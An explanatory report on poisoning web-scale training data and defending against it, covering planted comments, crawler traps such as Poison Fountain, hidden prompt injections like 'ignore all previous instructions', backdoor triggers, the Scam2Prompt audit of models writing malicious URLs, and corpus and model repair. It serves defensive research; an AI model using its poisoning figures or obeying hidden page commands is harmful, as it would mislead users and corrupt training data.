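In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published advice on these risks in *AI Data Security*. The document is mainly for organisations that use AI systems, but it has separate recommendations for three kinds of web-scale dataset.

For lists of URLs such as LAION-2B, one recommended defence is for curators to publish a hash of every item and for users to discard any download that doesn't match. Curators should also download the data again from time to time, and remove or review anything that has changed. They need to check that each download is the real page. In a test on cited web pages, Zhang found that counting every apparently successful download as the real page raised the share of sources that seemed to have changed from 5.8 to 21.9 per cent.

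For collections such as Wikipedia, the agencies recommend copying in random order or freezing edits until reviewers have seen them. They also advise users to take only copies that a trusted party has verified. Their document still describes Wikipedia as being copied at known times, but it cites the 2023 research and may be repeating it.

Its advice on ordinary web crawls is much less specific, because such crawls have no trusted curator and no original version to compare with. The agencies suggest trusting information only if it appears on many different websites. This may work for image captions but is risky for text. The Solana scammers put their documentation on at least four platforms, and the Pravda network copies the same articles across many sites. An honest report or a manual for a little-known program, however, may exist in only one place. Independent sources would be better evidence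 than many sites, but a filter can't easily tell whether sources are independent.

The agencies also suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples. Later experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that extra clean data would do little to stop a backdoor with a rare trigger.

NSA and its partners advise organisations not to use web-crawled data they can't check properly until better ways of establishing trust exist. They call filtering "a best-effort endeavor" and don't prescribe a method, but they ask dataset curators and model developers to provide test results showing how well their filters work. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) says the guidance was first published on 23 May 2025. The NSA document is marked version 1.0, so anyone who has to comply with it should check for a later version.

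## Malicious text on reputable sites

A domain can have the same honest owner for decades and still carry malicious text, because on many sites other people write some of the content. Readers comment under news articles, programmers upload code to GitHub, and anyone can answer a question on a forum. A domain list can only accept or reject a whole domain, so it can't exclude the copies of the solanaapis documentation on GitHub and Medium without excluding everything else on those sites.

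Some website operators themselves send generated nonsense or deliberately faulty code to crawlers, while showing human visitors the normal site. They do this to obstruct data collection or to damage models trained on the data.

### From a comment box to the corpus

Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment planted on somebody else's page would end up in training data. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

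P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered).

P(injectable) is the chance that a page accepts comments. P(captured) is the chance that a comment on such a page survives crawling and text extraction. P(not filtered) is the chance that the page then passes the corpus builder's filters.

To estimate P(injectable), the researchers searched 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot for signs of comment software, and found comments on 3.4 per cent. To avoid spamming real sites, they then worked offline, replacing genuine comments in the archived pages with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They processed these pages with the open software behind the Dolma 3 corpus, and its text extractor kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments.

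Most of the pages then failed a filter. Rules on such things as length, symbols and repetition passed 28.8 per cent of them. The English-language filter passed 40.4 per cent of the remainder, and the quality classifier passed 47.1 per cent of what was left. Together the filters kept about 5.5 per cent, and removing duplicate documents made no difference. The result is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

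or 0.13 per cent. The paper's introduction gives 0.15 per cent instead, which doesn't match the product of the three published figures.

The filters score whole pages, so whether a comment gets through seems to depend mainly on the page around it. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2 per cent of the time, which the researchers do not consider significantly different from the rate for pages with planted comments. They also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but the revised comments did not survive significantly more often.

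At a success rate of 0.13 per cent, an attacker who tried pages at random would need about 186,000 attempts to get 250 comments into the corpus. In earlier experiments, 250 documents were enough for a backdoor. A program can easily detect whether a page has a comment box, and if the attacker tries only pages that accept comments, P(injectable) drops out of the calculation and the number of attempts falls to about 6,300. But a comment of 37.5 words has only about 50 tokens, so 250 comments would contain roughly a thirtieth as much poisoned text as the documents in those experiments, which may well be too little.

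Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 per cent of documents is more than Wikipedia's 0.067 per cent share of Dolma 3. This comparison assumes an attacker who comments on every page that allows it, which would be about 73 million pages in a crawl the size of August's. It also compares a share of crawled pages with a share of a finished corpus.

The estimate is probably too high for ordinary comment spam. The 3.4 per cent figure covers all pages that show comments, including those that require an account or block automated posting. An appendix lists 372,883 pages with comments, of which 84,429 (23 per cent) had a form that accepted posts without an account. If that share applied to the main sample, the chance of inclusion would fall to about 0.03 per cent. But the appendix must describe a different sample, because it lists twice as many pages with comments as the researchers scanned according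 to the main text.

The study also doesn't account for moderators, who delete a lot of spam before any crawler arrives. The researchers posted comments only to their own test copies of WordPress. WordPress is the most common comment platform, and its default settings let anyone comment. They tested only one set of filters, and the large AI companies' crawlers and filters may behave differently.

### Why advertisements rarely get in

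Advertisements also let outsiders put text on reputable pages, but HalfLife suggests they are an ineffective way to get text into a corpus. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. About 93 per cent of the slots were empty placeholders, because scripts fill them only when a browser opens the page, and Common Crawl doesn't run scripts.

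A crawler that does run scripts would capture hardly any more advertising text. When the researchers reopened 10,000 of the pages in an automated browser, 76 per cent of the advertising slots held a frame from another site, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page. Another 5.6 per cent contained text, all of it either Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code. These results cover only advertisements that a network places automatically. Sponsored articles are part of the page's own text, so a crawler would capture them like any other article.

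### What planted comments do to a model

Graf and colleagues measured the effect by training models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Dolma 3 mixed with planted comments. The comments favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. The researchers then gave each model pairs of statements that differed only in which rival they favoured, and recorded how often it rated the statement favouring the attacker's choice as more likely. Models trained without the planted comments did so between 51 and 57 per cent of the time.

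The table shows how many percentage points the score rose when planted comments made up 0.1 per cent of the training tokens. Instruction tuning is further training on example conversations, which in this case contained no poison.

| Model size | Rise before instruction tuning | Rise after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
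| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Model size made little difference before tuning. After tuning, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. The small remaining values may be partly noise. In the largest model, for instance, the rise after tuning was 2.6 points in the table but 3.3 points with a tenth as much poison.

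The comments in these runs looked like chats between a user and an assistant, so a filter could recognise them. In the largest model, comments in ordinary prose worked almost as well before tuning, with a rise of 18.2 points, but had no effect after tuning.

This result is fairly reassuring for builders worried about bias towards a company or product. It is weaker evidence about backdoors, because the experiment had no trigger. A model of 1.3 billion parameters is also small by current standards, so the trend may not hold for larger models.

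### Crawler traps and Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain is a real example of cloaking aimed at training crawlers. The service generates text and code with deliberate mistakes. Website operators can set their servers to forward requests from crawlers to it, so the faulty text appears under the address of an otherwise normal site. According to Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, the project's stated aim is to damage machine intelligence, which its website describes as a threat to humanity.

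In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched Common Crawl for this material. They collected addresses that Reddit users had disclosed as serving generated pages, kept the eight that remained after checks, and downloaded every archived page from them. Three of the eight had output in the crawls of January to June 2026, totaling 564 distinct documents. Of these, 495 came from a trap called Nepenthes, 55 from a blogger's own trap, and 14 from Poison Fountain. Common Crawl also held 4,353 documents of generated text from two sites run by the developer of Iocaine, another trap.

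The tools' developers ran all of these sites. The researchers checked one independent site that used Poison Fountain, and Common Crawl had no record of it. Other site owners may well have forwarded crawlers to the service without saying so on Reddit. Their pages would be hard to find because Poison Fountain generates new text for every request, so searching for known copies doesn't work.

At least one trap page reached a finished corpus. Common Crawl captured 53 Nepenthes pages in 2025, early enough to be in the released version of FineWeb. Two crawls captured 36 of those pages. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from those two crawls and found one of the pages. It was fluent-looking nonsense about the Red Sox and the population of Las Vegas, and FineWeb's language filter had rated it as English with 98.5 per cent confidence.

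The researchers also ran generated text through copies of the filters used to build three open corpora. The table shows how much of each kind of text passed.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, trained on web pages | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

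Poison Fountain's text passed two sets of filters at a higher rate than ordinary crawled pages, partly because only 28 per cent of the ordinary pages were in English. FineWeb's filters removed nearly all of the genuine documentation but kept 13 per cent of the imitation, so they clearly do not select for accuracy. They also kept 69.1 per cent of the text from the blogger's home-made trap, but the researchers could change results like that sharply by reformatting the text, without improving it.

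Poisoned and ordinary code were even harder to separate. The filters used for StarCoder2, an open code model, kept 93.6 per cent of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0 per cent of ordinary code from GitHub. Three annotators examined 164 of the Poison Fountain code samples and found mistakes, such as misused library functions or broken logic, in 66.5 per cent. Among the samples that passed the filters, the share was 65.2 per cent. Ordinary repositories also contain broken code, so these figures would be more informative alongside a defect rate for ordinary code checked in the same way.

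The code test was hypothetical, since StarCoder2 was trained on repository files and Poison Fountain serves web pages. But somebody has already written a tool that packages the faulty code into repositories and uploads them to GitHub. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not train a model on any of this material, so its effect is unknown. A few dozen varied mistakes without a repeated trigger would presumably have little effect.

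### Instructions hidden in pages

Some pages contain commands for any language model that reads them, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion URLs from Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases typical of such commands. They found 12,075 genuine cases on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Two services that scan internet-connected machines added a few thousand more, for a total of 15,387.

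Many of the commands were pranks or attempts to keep AI systems away. The most common was an instruction to return random numbers. About 1,500 were meant to improve somebody's reputation, and roughly 4,000 were meant to protect the page's content. Google ran a similar search of Common Crawl and found 32 per cent more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026).

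These commands mainly threaten models that read the page while doing a task. Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models this way and found that the models followed the commands in at most 8 per cent of trials. During training, the commands are only more text to predict. But someone could hide text meant to poison training data in the same places, so a corpus builder has some reason to check them.

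Text extraction should already remove many of the commands, because about 70 per cent were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, such as HTML comments and metadata. Some of the rest were in the part that a browser does display, but styled to be hard to see, for example in tiny or nearly transparent letters. An extractor that ignores styling will copy those into the corpus as normal text. The builder can drop them by checking the styling first, although honest pages also hide text in menus and expandable sections.

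Searching for typical phrases takes few resources but produces many false positives. Of the 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, 57 per cent were harmless, and many of those were presumably tutorials and articles about prompt injection. Google also reports an overwhelming number of false positives, many of them in research papers. Deleting every matching page would remove only about 20,000 pages from half a snapshot, but those pages contain much of what a model could learn about this kind of attack.

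Hidden commands are rare even in files written specifically for language models. Some websites publish a file called llms.txt, which gives a model a short guide to the site. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* covers 584,107 of them. According to Search Engine Journal, ten matched the strictest test for hidden commands, and only four of those were genuine.

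### Checking links inside pages

If a tutorial on a reputable site contains a scam address, the builder can catch it by looking up every address in the page instead of only the page's own. This works best before text extraction, which can discard link targets that could reveal that the page promotes a scam.

The amount of work depends on the number of addresses. Gowtham and colleagues report that written-out addresses made up 1.13 per cent of tokens in the FLUX corpus, if that percentage refers to the smaller of their two totals. At the same rate, and assuming 20 tokens per address, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would contain about 8.5 billion addresses. Many would be repeats, and a program can compare them with a downloaded list with little computation. If its false positive rate were 0.01 per cent, the program would wrongly flag about 850,000 of the 8.5 billion.

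To avoid losing a whole page to a false positive, the builder can delete just the address, and remove the surrounding passage or everything from the author's account only after a second sign of trouble. A page that mentions fifty reported domains once each is probably a security report, whereas one that repeats a single reported domain throughout its code samples is probably part of the scam.

The evidence for link checking is indirect, because Chen and colleagues checked addresses in code that models had written, not in a training corpus. The method also misses malicious addresses that threat feeds have not yet listed or never list.

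Filtering can also miss references to software packages or domains that nobody has registered yet. Researchers at the security company Pandex examined llms.txt files on 6,214 domains belonging to large companies and defence contractors. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that files on 120 of the domains contained such references. Anyone could register one of these names and serve malware from it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*, the team found one case where someone already had.

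The Pandex study covered AI agents that read the files during a task, but a model could also learn the same installation commands in training. Threat feeds don't list unregistered domains, so a builder can check whether each linked domain exists and whether it was registered after the page was captured. If it was registered later, the link may now lead to a different owner's site. Old pages contain many dead links, so this test would flag many harmless ones. It makes more sense for installation commands and code samples than for ordinary text.

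### Deleting all links

Deleting every address, as FLUX and RefinedWeb did, requires no lookups and works on scam sites that nobody has reported. In FLUX, it removed only 1.13 per cent of tokens.

A filter that deletes every web address does heavy damage to programming documentation and to references, which lose their sources. If one address in a thousand were malicious, the filter would delete 999 useful or harmless addresses for each malicious one. A model that has rarely seen the correct address might also invent one, which a scammer could then register.

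A compromise would be to keep addresses on well-known domains and replace the rest with a placeholder. This is untested, would favour large sites, and would keep links to malicious repositories on GitHub. None of these versions suits a separate code corpus, because removing an address from a program can break it.

### Separating comments from the main text

Graf and colleagues suggest that the extractor could drop comments or filter them more strictly than the rest of the page, but they did not test this. The idea looks practical because, in their appendix, 85 per cent of the pages with comments used WordPress, so rules for WordPress would cover most of them. Applying those rules would add little overhead to extraction.

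Dropping all comments from blogs and newspapers might be acceptable, though the builder would lose corrections, local knowledge and some informal writing, which may be scarce elsewhere in the corpus. On forums and question-and-answer sites, users write the main text, so dropping their contributions would leave almost nothing. Stricter quality filters might suit those sites better, but they could also remove good answers, many of which are short and badly punctuated.

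The researchers also suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. This is easier than finding the boundaries of each comment, but it penalises small WordPress blogs that keep the default settings, even if nobody has ever posted spam there.

### Comparing snapshots

Another of their untested proposals is to compare a page with its earlier captures and treat new comments as riskier. A capture from before an attack would show which passages were added later. Each page would need an index lookup and a second extraction, which would roughly double the extraction work.

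Comparing pages with earlier captures can't cover the whole crawl, because many URLs in each snapshot are new. New comments are also normal on any active site, so flagging all of them would mostly catch comments from honest people.

The comparison would be more useful if the builder also looked for the same new passage on many unrelated sites. Ordinary deduplication misses copied comments because it compares whole documents, and a comment is only a small part of a page. Searching for repeated passages would find them, but it would also find quotations, advertising slogans and legal notices, and would miss reworded copies.

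### Rewriting pages

Having a language model rewrite pages before training leaves most planted claims in place, but it can break a backdoor. Graf and colleagues also tested rewriting on text meant to make a model comply with harmful requests. In that test, 70 per cent of the harmful answers survived, but only 6.7 per cent of the trigger strings did. Without its trigger, the backdoor can't work as planned, although most of the harmful answers remain in the corpus.

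The triggers in that test were odd strings that a good editor would delete. A trigger made of ordinary words would probably survive rewriting more often. Rewriting also requires running a language model over the entire text, which takes far more computation than any of the other filters, and it can add mistakes to correct pages. If the model turns every page into Wikipedia-style English, it removes dialect from the corpus.

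### Classifiers for harmful content

A classifier based on a page's text can flag harmful content regardless of the site's reputation. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called HarmFormer, which covers hate and violence, ideological harm (including misinformation), sexual content, illegal activities and self-harm. For each subject, it labels a page as safe, as neutral discussion of the subject, or as harmful. A filter that uses these labels should therefore keep a page about preventing suicide and remove one that encourages it.

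HarmFormer found 81 per cent of the harmful pages in its test set, and 88 per cent of the pages it flagged were harmful. The figures for hate and violence were much lower, at 44 and 59 per cent. Most of the false positives were news reports that described harm without supporting it. The classifier handles only English.

The classifier probably performs worse than these results suggest. A larger language model had labelled the test pages, and that model found only 79 per cent of the harmful pages in a set of 491 that human experts also labelled. Mendu and colleagues had also removed many safe pages from their data to balance it, so the classifier's precision would be lower on a real crawl.

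Checking the August crawl with HarmFormer would take a moderate amount of computation. The model has 149 million parameters and processes up to 1,024 tokens of a page. If each token takes two operations per parameter and a processor performs 100 trillion operations a second, one processor would check the crawl in about 75 days, and a hundred would do it in less than a day.

The classifier would do little against the pages that matter most for poisoning. The solanaapis documentation, a polite description of a trading service, fits none of the five subjects, and neither do comments that praise Boeing. A builder could train a similar classifier on scam documentation, but would first need enough labelled examples.

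Lists of banned words need less compute than classifiers, but their false positives affect some groups more than others. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that the word list used for C4 disproportionately removed text by and about minorities, including writing in African American English and pages that mentioned gay and lesbian people. A classifier can repeat this pattern if its training labels contain the same bias. The builder should therefore compare removals by dialect as well as by language and subject.

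### Checking whether the text is correct

For material like Poison Fountain's, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend checking facts, library functions and the behaviour of programs, but their results show that this is hard to automate. They gave six language models the same instructions as the human annotators. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored between 0.16 and 0.57, compared with 0.92 among the humans.

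A filter based on simple tests of code can delete ordinary files at a higher rate than faulty ones. One such test checks whether the libraries that a file tries to load exist. In the study, 10 per cent of the ordinary files from The Stack, a large public code collection, failed this test, compared with 3 per cent of Poison Fountain's files. Real projects often load private or outdated libraries, which probably explains much of the difference.

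Running the code would catch more of the broken logic, but most files don't run on their own, and somebody has to specify the correct result. Running unknown code also requires an isolated machine. Testing code this way could be worthwhile for a small, carefully chosen collection that the developer plans to use heavily, but not for every file on GitHub.

Three people showed that Poison Fountain's output was bad by checking 322 samples by hand, and a builder can do the same for any source that supplies an unusual amount of text or code. If most of a sample is wrong, the builder can exclude the whole source without judging each document. A builder can also follow the Reddit communities where the operators post announcements and add the addresses they share to a blocklist. All three addresses where Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found archived output in their main search came from Reddit posts.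 But this won't identify the ordinary websites that quietly forward crawlers to the service.

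## Testing the cleaned corpus and the trained model

To estimate how much malicious material the filters missed, a builder can sample the finished corpus, look up its domains again later, and send test pages through the pipeline. After training, the builder can also ask the model for code and check the links in it.

### Random samples

When malicious pages are rare, even a clean sample leaves room for many of them. If a share p of all pages is malicious, the chance of drawing n random pages without finding one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives a 95 per cent upper bound:

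p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

A builder who reads 3,000 random pages and finds nothing malicious can put the upper bound on the share of malicious pages at about 0.1 per cent. A corpus of a billion pages could then still contain a million malicious ones. To lower the bound to 250 pages, the number that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, reviewers would have to read 12 million pages and find none. At one minute a page, that would take one person more than a century of working time.

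The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every malicious page they see. If they recognise only half, the bound doubles to two million. Mixing known malicious pages into the reviewers' queue shows how many they miss.

A clean sample gives very little information about the filters' recall. If they removed 100,000 malicious pages, their recall could be 9 per cent (a million left) or 100 per cent (none left), and the sample of 3,000 is too small to distinguish the two.

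Reviewers learn more from the same number of pages if they sample from a group where malicious pages are likely, such as pages with code that sends data to little-known domains. If that group has 10 million pages and a random sample of 3,000 contains no malicious ones, the upper bound is about 10,000 malicious pages, although only for that group. Sampling domains at random and reading one page from each also helps, because a few very large sites would otherwise make up much of the sample.

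Removed pages need their own sample, drawn separately for each filter. If 60 of 400 pages sampled from one filter's removals are harmless, about 15 per cent of that filter's removals were mistakes, give or take roughly 3.5 percentage points.

### Looking up the domains again

Rechecking a corpus against newer blocklists also measures how well the first check worked. If the filter removed 20,000 malicious domains before training, and six months later the lists include another 5,000 that it kept, its recall was at most 80 per cent. Recall was lower still if some malicious domains in the corpus never reach a list.

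The builder should leave out domains that someone bought after the crawl, since their pages in the corpus came from the previous owner. If a model has already trained on the pages, the builder at least knows which addresses to look for in its output.

### Marked test pages

A marked test page is a harmless page that the builder writes, labels with a unique string, and adds to the raw crawl. Searching for the strings after each step shows how many test pages remain. Graf and colleagues similarly planted comments in archived pages.

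For scam documentation, the test pages could imitate the style of the solanaapis site but use domain names ending in .example, which nobody can register. The builder adds some of these domains to a test copy of the blocklist and varies how the URLs spell them, with capital letters or an extra subdomain. Cleaning should remove all of those pages, and any that remain point to a faulty lookup. The other domains stay off the blocklist, so only filters that read the text can catch their pages.

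The sampling formula works here too. If the filters remove all 3,000 test pages, their recall on pages of that kind is probably at least 99.9 per cent. But 3,000 pages from one template are close to a single test repeated 3,000 times, so the pages should come from several writers, preferably people who don't know the filters' rules.

Real malicious pages make a harder test. A builder can leave one threat feed out of the filter and count how many pages from that feed's domains get through. Because feeds copy from one another, the result may overstate how well the filter works. The builder has to delete the surviving test pages before training, and the unique strings make them easy to find.

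### The Scam2Prompt audit

Scam2Prompt measures how often a trained model writes code with a malicious URL in response to a programming request that contains no trick. Chen and colleagues left web search out of the main tests, so the URLs had to come from the model itself.

One test of trained models started with 307,383 scam URLs from the MetaMask and PhishFort lists, and 28,570 pages still had retrievable text. Three language models wrote short programming tasks based on each page, 265,114 in all. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3 then wrote code for the tasks. A program extracted the URLs from the code and looked them up in ChainPatrol, Google Safe Browsing and SecLookup. A URL counted as malicious if it had a match in any of the three.

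Across twelve combinations of task-writing and code-writing models, an average of 4.24 per cent of the generated programs contained a malicious URL, with a range of 3.19 to 5.94 per cent. The rate across all of the roughly 1.06 million programs was 4.15 per cent. Repeating part of the test with more random sampling made little difference.

The audit gives no measured error rate for its detectors, which aren't fully independent of the seeds. In the paper's worked example, ChainPatrol flagged several URLs because they were in MetaMask's list, which had also supplied seed addresses. Still, false positives probably don't explain the result. In one repeat run, GPT-4o produced 39,222 URLs, and the detectors flagged 4,664. If they wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of all the URLs, about 200 of those flags would be false.

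Chen and colleagues then built a harder test, called Innoc2Scam-bench, from the 3,150 tasks for which all four models had produced malicious URLs. They kept all 1,159 that didn't mention a known scam URL or domain and a random 400 of those that did. Three of the researchers reviewed these by hand and removed 182, mostly requests for a summary or for instructions that needed no code. The team gave the remaining 1,377 tasks to seven models released in 2025.

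| Model | Malicious code, all prompts | Malicious code, completed answers only | Blocked by content filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 22.3% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 24.7% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 37.8% | 8.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 44.1% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 45.3% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 45.6% | 45.9% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 47.3% | 47.9% | 0.9% |

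Much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead came from refusals. On the 637 prompts that all seven models completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 no longer differed significantly in the statistical test. GPT-5 also answered some requests with text instead of code, which lowered its rate a little.

MetaMask also confirmed 62 new malicious sites from the audit and added them to its blocklist. In the benchmark, the seven 2025 models produced 1,853 malicious domains for prompts that didn't mention a known scam address, and 1,105 of those domains were in neither seed list. Many were already offline when the researchers checked, and blocklists usually accept only live sites.

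### Why these are not everyday rates

Models wrote the prompts from scam pages, with instructions to use several keywords from each page so that an answer would lead back to it. Many prompts therefore name the scam's brand, such as one in the slides by Chen and colleagues that asks for code to earn rewards "on Appjuice Finance". Few programmers would make such a request unless they had already found the scam.

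Innoc2Scam-bench is even less typical, because it contains only prompts on which four models had already failed. Chen and colleagues call its results stress-test rates, not estimates of how often the problem occurs in normal use. GPT-4o was one of the four models, so it had failed on all 1,377 prompts, but it failed on only about half when the researchers ran them again two months later. They suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model. Chance probably played a part as well, since a prompt that makes a model fail once doesn't always do so again.

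Nobody has published how often ordinary requests produce programs containing malicious URLs, but even a rate far below the audit's 4 per cent could matter. If one request in a thousand (an invented figure) resembled the audit's original prompts, about 4 programs in 100,000 would contain a malicious URL. At ten million requests a day, that would be over 400 programs daily.

Tests with other kinds of questions give different figures. The security firm Netcraft asked models where to log in to 50 well-known brands. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Models Mislead Users on Login URLs*, 34 per cent of the 131 host names in the answers didn't belong to the brand. Most of those were unregistered or inactive, but 5 per cent of the total were active sites that belonged to someone else and weren't necessarily malicious. Each host name was counted only once, so the figures don't show how often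 a user would get a wrong one.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, sent 685,339 prompts about 913 brands to two small models from 2025. The answers contained 2.1 million different URLs, of which 13,229, or 0.61 per cent, were known to be malicious. The prompts weren't typical, because Unit 42 designed them to make the models invent web addresses.

### Whether the links came from training

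Chen and colleagues conclude from their results that scams have contaminated training data on a large scale. That may well be true, but a malicious link in an answer doesn't show which page the model learned it from, or whether the model learned it at all rather than guessing it.

In the researchers' own worked example, the seed was a cryptocurrency site at yomixio.com that called itself YoMix.IO, and the prompt asked for a script to use "the YoMix.IO API". The models wrote code for addresses on yomix.io, which the detectors also flagged. The researchers included the prompt in their benchmark because the models' domain differed from the seed. But the brand name is itself a domain name, so a model could copy it from the prompt and add "api" in front. Grok's code included a comment labelling the address as assumed.

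Unit 42 found cases that training data can't explain. In one case, on 8 March 2026, its two models, both released in the first half of 2025, produced addresses on a domain resembling a national postal service's online marketplace. Nobody owned the domain until 31 March, when a criminal registered it and put up a phishing site. The criminal and the models had apparently made the same guess about the domain's name, so removing pages from the corpus wouldn't have stopped the models from producing those addresses.

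All four models in the Scam2Prompt audit produced 2,029 of the same malicious domains, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the models' developers had crawled the same scam pages. But the models received the same prompts, so they could have constructed the same domains from the same brand names.

Because the models can guess domains, the 62 new listings may include sites created well after August 2024, the latest training cutoff of the four models. Registration dates would identify some of these guesses, because a model can't have memorised a domain that was first registered after its training cutoff.

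A builder with access to the corpus can also search it for each address the model produces. If the search covers every dataset used in training and doesn't find the address, the model guessed it. As a control, the builder can replace the scam's brand with an invented name and count how often the model still turns the name into a URL. The strongest test would be to train two small models, one with the suspect pages and one without, and compare their answers. Outsiders can do little of this for commercial models, because they can't search the corpus.

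### Results on 2026 models

Chen and colleagues' project website has results only for the seven models from 2025, all of which have successors. The closest measurements on later models concern software packages and code repositories instead of URLs.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the packages they mentioned didn't exist, about the same as for the best commercial models of 2024. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months, at least one of them with malware.

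The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had belonged to malware before the registries removed it. These suggestions are the closest parallel to a model retaining a scam address after the site is gone. But a model can invent a name that a criminal also thought of, so these suggestions don't prove memorisation either.

Models gave wrong repository names much less often when they searched the web. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) tested coding tools that were asked to fetch recent repositories. Four models that searched in most runs gave a wrong repository in 1.5 to 8 per cent of cases. Claude Opus 4.5, which also searched in most runs, gave none in 155 cases.

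Search can also lead a model to recommend malicious websites. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* describes an AI search tool that recommended a fake shop in 2026 when asked for the official website of Kohl's, an American department store. A tester should therefore run the same prompts with search on and off, because only the results with search off can be attributed to the training data.

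### Repairing the corpus

The simplest use of an audit is to add the malicious addresses it finds to the filter for the next corpus. The builder should also search the text for these addresses, which can find copies on reputable sites. Some of those copies belong to victims. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* found at least five people who had pasted one scammer's code into their public projects. Blocking the scammer's account would miss these copies, and excluding everything the victims published would remove too much.

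The builder should keep some of the audit's addresses out of the filter until after the next test. If they are all added, the filter will remove every known malicious site, and the test won't measure the filter's recall on unknown ones.

If a dataset is already public, its maintainers also have to reach the people who have copies. The best-known example is LAION-5B, a list of links to captioned images. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained links to child sexual abuse images, and that they had confirmed more than a thousand of these with outside help. LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, withdrew it and in August 2024 released Re-LAION-5B, with 2,236 such links removed. LAION found them by comparing the dataset with lists of links and image hashes from child-protection organisations, so nobody at LAION had to look at the images.

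The new version has about 5.5 billion links, so LAION removed roughly one in 2.5 million for this reason. A random sample would almost certainly have missed them. Anyone with the old dataset can compare it with the new one and delete the links that are no longer included. The new version also leaves out a great many harmless links, so the comparison doesn't produce a directory of illegal images.

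A maintainer could handle scam pages the same way, by giving each release a version number and telling users which rows to delete. But the filter finds only pages that someone has already listed, and a new release doesn't change a model trained on the old one.

### Repairing the model

Retraining a large model from scratch to remove a few hundred addresses would cost far too much. Unlearning is a cheaper alternative. The developer trains the finished model a little further to make it less likely to produce certain text. For a scam address, the training examples could pair the programming request with code that uses a legitimate service, and could also include ordinary requests to preserve the model's other abilities.

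Chen and colleagues recommend unlearning but did not test it. In other settings, researchers have often recovered supposedly unlearned material by rewording the question or training the model a little more. Unlearning also does little to stop a model from guessing addresses, because a model that no longer writes one address may build another from the same brand name. A developer who tries unlearning should test the model with reworded prompts and related brands, check that it can still code normally, and repeat these tests after any later training.

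General safety filters detected little of the malicious code in the audit. Chen and colleagues ran NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails on the malicious code from the seven models, using a safety model that classifies text by type of harm. It detected at most 0.7 per cent of any model's malicious programs, even though the researchers had added scam websites to its list of harms. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of 3,452 malicious outputs, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.4 per cent. These tools classify text by its apparent meaning, and a program that sends an order to an unfamiliar service looks like any other program.

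Asking the model to check its own links worked better, but not well enough. When GPT-4o had web search and was told to verify every URL, its rate on Innoc2Scam-bench fell from 50.0 to 29.4 per cent. Some searches returned no warning, and in other cases the model failed to act on what it found.

Models are also poor at judging a URL on its own. In *MalURLBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models malicious links with reassuring words in the address, such as a subdomain describing a popular video service. Depending on the model, 32.9 to 99.9 per cent of the attacks succeeded. Most of the models were old, but the prompts included warnings about possible attacks. A small model the researchers trained on 280 examples accepted far fewer of the links. However, the benchmark contains only malicious links, so it doesn't measure how many good ones that model would reject.

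Chen and colleagues instead recommend checking URLs in the output against threat databases before the user sees the code. As far as they knew, none of the commercial models did this at the time. They didn't measure how well it would work either, and their audit can't provide an estimate. The audit used the same three databases to define which URLs were malicious, so checking against them would catch every case by definition.

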